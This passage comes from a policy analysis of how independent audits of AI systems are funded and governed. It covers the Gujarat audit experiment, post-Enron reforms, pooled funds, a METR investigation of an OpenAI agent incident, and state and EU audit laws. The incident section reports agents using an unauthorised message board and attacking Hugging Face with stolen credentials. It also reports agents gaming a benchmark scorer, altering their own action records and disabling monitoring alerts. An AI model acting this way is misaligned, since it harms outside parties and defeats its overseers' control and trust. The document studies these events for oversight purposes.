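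Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the reformed system than at the others. This estimate is less certain than the one for reporting, because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because the regulator mainly punished extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

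Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. The parts also depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, they would pick lenient ones even at a fixed fee, and without back-checks an assigned auditor could take the higher fee and invent the readings. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

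The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warned that the results might fade after two years, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors. Gujarat's regulator acted on the results. According to 3ie (2019), a research funder that supported the study, it introduced random allocation, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors in January 2015.

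### From factories to AI models

The same basic incentive exists in AI, where a developer that selects its evaluator can shop around just as a factory could. Gujarat's three-year limit on audits of the same plant also suggests that rotation alone will not solve the problem, because an auditor who must leave one client still needs a reputation that will attract the next.

Back-checks also work for anything that a second team can measure again. Another firm could repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the bank's agent and compare the number of wrong refunds. METR's judgement about rogue deployments would be harder to recheck because there is no direct measurement to repeat. Planting faults to see whether the overseer finds them is a partial substitute.

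Random assignment will be harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat. There, 42 audit firms were at work in the first year of the study, and all of them could measure dust. Very few organisations can test whether a frontier model would help someone make a biological weapon. A frontier audit also takes much longer than the three one-day visits used in Gujarat, because the auditor has to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex work of this kind.

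The benefits may also be smaller in AI. Many of Gujarat's auditors were making up numbers, so there was a lot of room for improvement. Critics of AI evaluators complain mainly about personal ties, narrow scope and dependence on the developer for access, and a new source of money would fix only some of these problems. Evaluators paid by a fund would also need a right of access, or they would still have to keep the developer happy.

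Honest reports also need to lead to consequences. The dirtiest factories cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity. A developer that faces no penalty and loses no customers could publish an unflattering report and carry on as before.

### Arthur Andersen and the reforms after Enron

Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing Enron's accounts. Andersen ignored signs of fraud, as Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recount in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions when Enron collapsed.

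Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their audit clients. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may audit public companies, inspects auditors' work and can fine them. Public companies fund the board through a levy. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that this gives the board a virtually unlimited budget.

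The Act left companies free to hire and pay their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, had testified in favour of mandatory rotation, but Congress did not adopt it. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

The US model therefore relies on inspecting auditors, but outsiders cannot easily tell how well this works. PCAOB inspectors found far fewer deficiencies in the four biggest firms' audits in 2025 than in 2024. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of such a fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. The firms may have improved, or the inspectors may have changed their methods or become more lenient. Outsiders would have the same doubt about an inspectorate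 for AI auditors unless it published enough for them to compare its standards from year to year.

Before 2002, accountants had an oversight board set up by their own professional association, but it had little influence. According to the CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, the SEC planned a new system in private talks with the association and the five biggest firms, and never consulted the board as it had promised. AI evaluators who write their own standards could be ignored in the same way when governments and developers negotiate.

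### Six ways to pay

The table compares the main sources of money by who gains if an assessor goes easy on an AI system.

| Who pays | Who gains from a lenient finding | Other weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| The assessed company | The company, and an assessor that wants more work | The company can shop for a lenient assessor |
| The deployer | The developer; also the deployer, once it has committed to the system | The developer controls access, and small deployers can't afford deep tests |
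| A levy on developers | Developers, though none can reward an assessor directly | Developers may influence whoever runs the fund |
| Government | Ministers who want the country's AI industry to grow | Ministers who want to look tough may prefer a harsh finding |
| Insurers | An insurer eager to sell cover, until the claims arrive | A harsh finding can justify a higher premium |
| Philanthropy | Donors with shares in AI companies | Donors who fear a catastrophe may prefer an alarming finding |

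A deployer has the strongest reason to want an accurate assessment just before it buys a system. If a bank pays for a test of a developer's model before signing the contract, a lenient report could leave it with a faulty product. Once the system is in use, the bank has to reassure customers and justify its spending, so it may prefer a favorable report. And if the test covers an agent the bank built itself, the bank is both the deployer and the company being assessed.

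Credit ratings offer some evidence that it matters who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Insurers lose money when the systems they cover fail, so they have a reason to pay for accurate checks. Koivula and Tlaie point to a German precedent. After a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. But a flaw in a popular AI model could hurt thousands of companies on the same day, whereas a boiler explosion damages one site. An insurer that has capped its liability at $100 million also has little reason to pay for tests to prevent a $10 billion disaster. Koivula and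 Tlaie think insurance would work as an incentive only with strong liability laws.

Philanthropy has filled much of the funding gap so far. AVERI, for example, raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. Donations let an evaluator start work without waiting for a new law, but Koivula and Tlaie call them too unpredictable and too small to support an industry of assessors. The donors' own interests also remain a problem.

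### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie, who held fellowships at organisations concerned with AI risk, want frontier developers to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The fund, not the developers, would select and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to show relevant experience and good security, and would move to a different developer after a set period. They would have a protected way to report interference, and the fund's rules would allow sanctions against companies that retaliate.

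One suggestion is that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which would be roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit, which provides a moderate level of assurance, costs at least about $1 million. Even the smallest contribution could pay for several such audits a year, so cost is a weak reason for leading developers to refuse.

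The proposal relies on the developers' own Frontier Model Forum to bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. The Decoder's *AI Safety gets a push from Chris Meserole* reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies have already committed more than $10 million to the Forum's AI Safety Fund. This is evidence that competitors will share the cost of research, but not that they will keep paying assessors who embarrass them. In a voluntary fund, a developer that dislikes a report can threaten to leave, and the largest contributor's threat would matter most.

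### A federal clearinghouse

In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a federal clearinghouse, which would involve the government more than a pooled fund would. The clearinghouse would set minimum standards for AI auditors, accredit those that met them and oversee their work. Companies that opted in would pay a fee towards the audits, and the clearinghouse, as a neutral intermediary, would assign each company an auditor.

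The proposal combines central assignment, central funding and a check on the auditor, as the Gujarat reform did. It would leave testing to private auditors, on the expectation that recent Supreme Court decisions will weaken the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But the government would still oversee the clearinghouse, so a partisan administration could pressure the people who accredit and assign auditors. A board with members appointed by different bodies for long, overlapping terms would be harder to capture.

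The opt-in fee is the bigger weakness, because developers that expect good results have the most to gain from joining and those that most need an audit can stay out. Even in Gujarat, where the regulator could close a plant for failing to submit an audit, about 30% of the plants in the study submitted none in a given year, usually claiming they were ineligible. A voluntary clearinghouse would probably need large customers or insurers to insist on its reports.

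A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) proposes that the government pay the full cost of classified tests of frontier models' hacking abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the standard for these tests and decides which models meet it. Under the proposal, federally funded research centres, usually run by universities or non-profits, would do the testing, and the NSA would make the final decision.

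Developers have no control over these centres' income. The memo suggests a budget of $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, for an initial 15 to 30 evaluations annually. The later budgets come to roughly $0.7 million to $3.3 million per evaluation. However, the money would come from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so a centre might hesitate to contradict the agency. The reports would also be classified, so they would be of little use to a bank choosing a model.

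### Levies, skills and politics

A mandatory levy on developers requires a law, and legislators may not act until something goes badly wrong. Congress created the PCAOB and its levy only after Enron. In the meantime, developers could sign binding contracts with a fund that require them to pay several years in advance. This would weaken any threat to leave, though a company could still decline to renew.

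Central assignment may also send an assessor who lacks the right expertise. A firm that is good at testing refund agents could know little about virology. The clearinghouse could choose at random from the firms qualified in each subject, but some subjects would have very few. If only three evaluators can test for biological risks and two have recent ties to the developer, only one is left to choose. In such cases the clearinghouse should publish its reasons for the choice and pay a second team to repeat part of the work.

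Accreditation can keep out the worst assessors. The AI Verify Foundation in Singapore runs an accreditation scheme for AI testers, described in its *AI Tester Accreditation*. The Foundation warns buyers that accreditation doesn't remove all risk, and an accredited tester may still be the wrong one for a particular system.

Government money brings political pressure, which is already a concern in the United States. NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026) reports that the country's AI-testing centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing reports. This doesn't prove that anyone altered a result, but outsiders can't check unpublished results. Fixed multi-year funding and a legal duty to publish would protect a government tester better than a promise of independence.

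Taking the choice of auditor away from the company is probably more important than having someone else pay. If a regulator assigns the auditor and fixes the fee, the company can pay without gaining much influence. If the company chooses from a list, it can look for a lenient auditor even when someone else pays. The Gujarat experiment can't confirm this, because it changed who chose the auditors and who paid them at the same time.

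The bank could act before any of these schemes exists. For its own agent, it could ask its regulator to pick the audit firm from a list of qualified ones. It could also agree to a fixed fee for three years and commit in advance to publishing the result. For the developer's model, it could share the cost of an audit with other buyers. Twenty banks paying $50,000 each would raise $1 million, about the minimum for an AAL-2 audit, and together they would be much more likely than any single bank to persuade the developer to open its files.

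## What happened when outsiders investigated a serious AI incident?

OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate the attack its own agents had carried out on Hugging Face in July 2026. The investigators learned a great deal about what the agents did, but they did not examine why OpenAI's safeguards failed to stop the attack, because their agreement with the company excluded that question.

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were mainly looking for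 information to help them fool the benchmark's scoring program. About 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

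### Six days at OpenAI's offices

METR and OpenAI reached an agreement on 29 July, and the investigators started work at OpenAI that evening. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR. They planned to stay for two days.

OpenAI first gave the outside investigators about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. They asked for more and received about 200 others, plus the full contents of the message board, which arrived late on the last day. In their draft report, they warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how complete the data was.

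On 3 August they sent OpenAI a list of the data they would need to be more certain. They also offered to go ahead with what they had, as long as the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose this quicker option, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble everything, and invited them back for 5 and 6 August.

On that second visit, the investigators found a way to measure the gaps in the transcripts. They picked 100 messages from the board at random, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the author of only three of the 15. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then put together a much larger set of transcripts and invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August.

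The new set contained 1,196 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected with a simple search for agents that used the message board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to a likely author. In all, they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, which they believe covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. They also found that some agents had altered parts of the records of their own actions.

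If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the report would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity. Other investigators could copy the random check, because it tests whether a company has handed over enough without relying on the company's opinion. However, OpenAI supplied the messages as well as the transcripts, so the check could not reveal activity missing from both.

### What OpenAI controlled

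OpenAI set the investigation to cover 26 June to 13 July. It explained that an agent had first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on the first date, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on the second. The investigators could not look into agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, both of which OpenAI had disclosed.

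The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was a fair question because the benchmark's makers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the required way. The agreement did not cover whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned repairs would help.

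OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report, apart from an outline of the scope and terms. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in a private version. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so they paraphrased others. They stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also remained free to give personal opinions, and one of them called the attack a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

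In a footnote, the investigators write that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but a reader can't tell which sentences would have been more critical without this worry. It therefore seems sensible to put more weight on the report's counts and examples than on its tone.

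### An OpenAI model did most of the reading

*Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) estimates that the transcripts alone contained about as much text as 10,000 novels. At eight hours a novel, one person working full-time would need about 40 years to read them. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI.

They therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that had played a small part in the attack. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, roughly $300 per transcript. Brundage and colleagues expect a whole audit at their lowest level of assurance to cost about the same total.

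The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of them. One analyst overlooked a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Albergotti quotes Greenblatt as half-jokingly calling the project a "slop-vestigation".

Some analysts were also too charitable to the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

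METR saw no evidence that Sol had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. A dishonest analyst could hardly have invented 70,000 messages, but one inclined to excuse other agents could easily have missed their reasoning about escaping detection by people. The analysts' reassuring finding that agents only very rarely reasoned this way is therefore one of the report's weakest, though OpenAI's researchers had formed the same impression.

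A model from another developer would probably have shared fewer of Sol's blind spots, but using one would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor. The investigators might have avoided both problems by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on OpenAI's own computers. They could also have planted a few transcripts containing known deception and counted how many the analysts caught, although six days left little time for extra tests.

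### Was it worth doing on these terms?

The main complaints listed in Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) were that the investigators got only six days and that OpenAI confined them to the attack on Hugging Face, although its agents had also broken into OpenAI's own network. In TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge criticises the method, saying that researchers are relying on "unproven and currently flawed tools" to make up for a severe shortage of human time. TNW adds that the tool came from the same company that was being investigated and was funding the work. Some readers argued that the report didn't deserve to be called independent or that the investigators should have refused the terms.

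The investigators reply that bringing in outsiders early, while a company is still working out what happened, is very valuable. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, let them interview nine of its researchers in some depth and raised their computing limit tenfold. They say the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". The terms were better than those METR used to get. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that it did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found, and that nobody should call that work an audit.

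If METR had refused, the public would have had only OpenAI's account, which was published on the same day as METR's report (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). According to *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, OpenAI's account contains essentially no direct quotations of the models' reasoning. METR's report shows agents recognising that the attack was outside their instructions and carrying on. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. Platformer notes that OpenAI had no obligation to make this level of detail public.

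The two reports do not independently confirm each other. OpenAI drew partly on METR's work for its own report. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and the agreement did not cover checking that report's claims.

On balance, the investigators were right to accept the terms, mainly because they published them. The danger is that the next developer will offer the same terms and present them as standard. Whoever investigates that developer should insist on the same access to data and staff but should not accept the same limits.

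### How independent was it?

The investigators' ties to OpenAI drew less attention in August than they did later. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was not one of the three investigators, but she used to be a researcher at OpenAI, as her interviewer mentions in *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*. One investigator is married to Paul Christiano, who is now on the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says its policy is to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it can't remove.

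| Condition | What happened | Did the case meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| No stake in the result | METR took no fee, but it used free credits and needs OpenAI's cooperation for future work | Partly |
| No control by the company | OpenAI doesn't own or run METR, but it controlled the offices, the data and the length of each visit | Partly |
| Freedom to set scope and methods | The investigators chose their analyses; OpenAI set the dates, and the agreement excluded its safeguards | Methods mostly, scope no |
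| Freedom to publish | OpenAI could redact non-public information, and METR could say whether important material was missing | Partly |
| Limits on staff movement | METR's founder once worked at OpenAI, and a spouse later joined its foundation's board | Hard to judge without the investigators' full job histories |
| Disclosure of ties | The report describes the credits, the redactions and the worry about future invitations | Mostly |
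| Competence | The investigators knew AI agents well but relied on unreliable AI analysts | Partly |
| A check on the overseer | OpenAI repeated one of the data checks, but outsiders can't examine the transcripts | No |

The limits on scope probably did more harm than the free credits, which got more press coverage. The investigators had already used the credits, so they had no reason to reach a particular conclusion in return for them. They could also describe the credits openly, but honesty could not make up for the questions they had agreed not to ask.

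The investigators also had little bargaining power. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, so the two sides settled the terms within about a week, during a crisis. A developer could instead agree on access, scope and publication with an investigator before anyone knows how embarrassing the next incident will be. The bank could do the same in its contract with the company that supplies its model. If the bank's agent started sending customers' details to strangers, an investigator could then begin with the complete logs instead of negotiating for them.

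### Finding the cause

METR had published a proposal for such investigations the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log all incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR's Frontier Risk Report had already documented 44 incidents at the leading developers.

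A full investigation would establish what happened and then find its cause. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause. They would need to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also train versions of a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests shorter ones to give the public basic facts sooner. The OpenAI investigation was one of the shorter type.

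Investigators at OpenAI couldn't have attempted the reproduction test on the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution after an attack, but it made the most important evidence unavailable. A company could instead keep such a model running in a sealed environment that only investigators may use.

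Experts quoted by Common Dreams want a new federal agency to investigate AI companies, with the power to subpoena evidence. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States. In *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*, MacKenzie describes a more modest request from a coalition that asked the government to investigate this one incident with help from independent auditors.

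Air accidents are a useful comparison because the NTSB also depends on the companies it investigates for expertise. Engineers from the airline and the manufacturer help it establish the facts, but they don't decide the cause or edit the report. An AI agency could use OpenAI's researchers in the same way, which would ease the shortage of independent experts. The NTSB can't fine anyone, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to be defensive.

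Aircraft also carry flight recorders designed for investigators. OpenAI's transcripts did not show when each action happened, and the company said it lacked the time and computing power to work this out. The investigators had to estimate the timing from clues, such as moments when an agent had checked the clock. Investigators can't subpoena records that a company never kept, so an AI version of the NTSB would need record-keeping rules in place before the next incident.

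### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public, and calls its conduct a public nuisance under state law. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI built and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Bonta also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

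OpenAI answered that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the steps it has taken since July, including publishing technical and independent reports. Those publications are fair evidence of openness, but METR's report does little to help OpenAI against the main accusation, because Bonta's case is about safeguards, which METR had agreed not to assess. The court case could fill this gap, since a state that sues a company can demand internal documents that METR could only have requested.

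The lawsuit may also make companies more secretive. Boone writes that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure, in October, that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers at other developers could reasonably conclude that OpenAI would have been safer saying less. California's frontier AI law didn't even require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. As long as disclosure is voluntary, a company that opens its files to outsiders takes a legal risk that a more secretive competitor avoids.

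## What does the law require, and have mandatory audits worked?

As of December 2026, few laws require AI companies to undergo outside checks. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest frontier developers from 2028, and the European Union has a voluntary code that calls for outside tests of the riskiest general-purpose models. Most other laws rely on companies' reports about themselves. The best-studied mandate so far, New York City's law on automated hiring tools, led very few employers to publish an audit.

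| Law or proposal | Who faces a check | Who does the checking | When | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | An auditor the developer hires | Yearly from 2028 | Publication, and fines if the developer broke the law |
| Massachusetts Senate provision (not yet law) | Large frontier developers | Evaluators and auditors the developer hires | Evaluation at least every 120 days, audit yearly | Publication; the state could not halt development |
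| New York State, RAISE Act | Nobody faces an outside check | Developers report on themselves | From January 2027 | Fines if the developer broke the law |
| California, SB 813 | Anyone who volunteers | An organisation the state has designated | At any stage | A court may consider the audit |
| Great American AI Act (federal draft) | Large frontier developers | An auditor with a federal licence | Twice a year | Referral to the US Attorney General |
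| EU code for general-purpose models | Developers that signed it, for their riskiest models | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Before and after release | The developer must reduce the risk; regulators can restrict the model |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Whoever supplies the system | Usually the supplier itself | Before sale, then continuously | Repair, withdrawal or a fine |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools | An independent auditor | Within the year before use | Publication only, because there is no pass mark |

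### Compliance audits in Illinois

Illinois passed its AI safety law in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Each of these companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model would have to contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

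The auditor checks whether the company complied with its own framework. If the framework requires a biological weapons test before every release, the auditor looks for evidence that the test took place. The auditor does not have to rerun the test or judge whether the company set its danger threshold too high. A company with a lenient framework could therefore pass more easily than one with a strict framework and a few lapses.

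The Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the developer to show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted copies of its published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises without taking notes away. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must disclose the audit team's conflicts of interest.

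The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so the law keeps the main incentive that corrupted pollution audits in Gujarat. The developer also redacts the report itself and publishes it within 30 days. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the state's law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a far smaller share for the leading developers, which may worry more about bad publicity.

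### Massachusetts and the 120-day evaluation

Massachusetts may go further. In July 2026 its Senate passed a provision that would require leading developers to have their models' catastrophic risks independently reviewed at least every 120 days. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that no other US state has such a requirement. OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compares the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

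The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment offered the day before the vote, would require the developer to publish a risk report and update it at least every 180 days. An outside evaluator with access to the developer's most capable models would then independently assess each type of catastrophic risk. The evaluator would also state whether they disagree with the developer's report and whether its redactions were appropriate. A separate yearly audit would cover compliance, as in Illinois.

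The amendment has stronger protections for independence than the Illinois text. Evaluators publish their own reports, though these may still contain redactions. Before taking on an evaluation, they must tell the attorney general who funds them and what other work they have recently done for the developer. The attorney general would explore licensing evaluators and could publish ratings of them, based partly on their record of finding real problems.

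The rules on money contradict each other. The evaluator must not depend financially on the developer, but the developer may pay the evaluator at market rates if the state has arranged no other funding. An evaluator with only two or three such clients would depend on each of them in any ordinary sense. However, the amendment tells the attorney general to provide or arrange pooled funding, subject to the state budget.

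The cost of three reviews a year should be manageable. If each cost $300,000 to $600,000, as the lowest level of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose would, the total would be $0.9 million to $1.8 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is at most 0.36% of revenue.

The provision may never become law. It is part of an economic development bill, and the version that the Massachusetts House of Representatives passed contains nothing about frontier AI. Negotiators from the two chambers received the bill on 30 July and had not agreed by 3 December (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The bill will die unless both chambers pass a final version by 5 January 2027.

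### New York State drops the audit

New York State's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not require outside audits. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the first draft would have required large developers to hire auditors and report to the attorney general every year, but the final law omits this requirement. California's 2025 law on frontier AI lost a similar requirement, even though the state's own working group had recommended outside audits.

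New York developers must instead publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and register with a new state office, which opened its online portal on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The public will not be able to get the incident reports through the state's public records law.

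Several kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or catastrophe. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, might not have to be reported, even though it is the kind of warning a regulator would most want.

The office is also very new. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time appointment in September. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's financial regulator, which houses the office, has broad power to write rules under the Act. The requirements could therefore grow, but for now the state will mostly review what developers choose to disclose.

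### California designates auditors but requires no audits

California has started by defining who is qualified to audit AI systems. SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, creates a category of "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state has recognised as expert in assessing AI risks. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for recognition and a procedure for suspending organisations for misconduct. A companion measure, AB 1405, provides for a registry of AI auditors, due in 2029.

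GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An organisation may accept a market-rate fee from the company under assessment, but not a fee that depends on the result. The text rules out "operational or management dependence" on the company but, unlike the Massachusetts amendment, does not rule out financial dependence. An organisation with a single client might therefore qualify if it convinced the agency that the money did not affect its judgement.

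SB 813 does not require anyone to hire one of these organisations. It covers ordinary AI systems as well as frontier models, so a California bank could choose to have one examine its refund agent.

The first version of the bill gave companies a strong incentive to take part, because anyone injured by a certified AI product would have had to prove intentional misconduct to win damages. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in its certified self-driving software but sends the cars out anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered anything from the company or the software's developer.

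The committee also expected certifiers to lower their standards as they competed for clients. Fathom, the group that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify. The bill's author replaced the shield with a weaker one. A court would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person produced evidence to the contrary. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's drafts, shows that legislators later removed this presumption too. In the final text, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

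The final wording is much fairer to injured people, who had no say in choosing the certifier. But it gives developers little reason to volunteer for an audit. Although a good audit might help a developer in court, a bad one might help whoever is suing. The developers that most need an audit therefore have reason to stay out, as with a voluntary clearinghouse.

California has repeatedly considered making audits compulsory. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists bills on frontier models, companion chatbots and health care that once contained audit requirements, none of which had become law with the requirement intact by July. On 7 December, Washenko (2026) reported in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that a new bill, the Assure Act, would put outside safety auditors in major AI companies and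 extend the state's AI rules to more companies.

### Outside testing and self-assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Developers may do this testing themselves, but the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which they can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires outside testers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused.

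Developers that sign the Code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. They can skip the outside test if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the full process. They can also skip it if they searched early enough, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

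The second exception is realistic, because so few organisations can test for biological risks. But a developer that doesn't want an evaluator could also use it. If the developer offers poor access and a tight deadline, good evaluators may decline, and the developer can then say it tried to find one.

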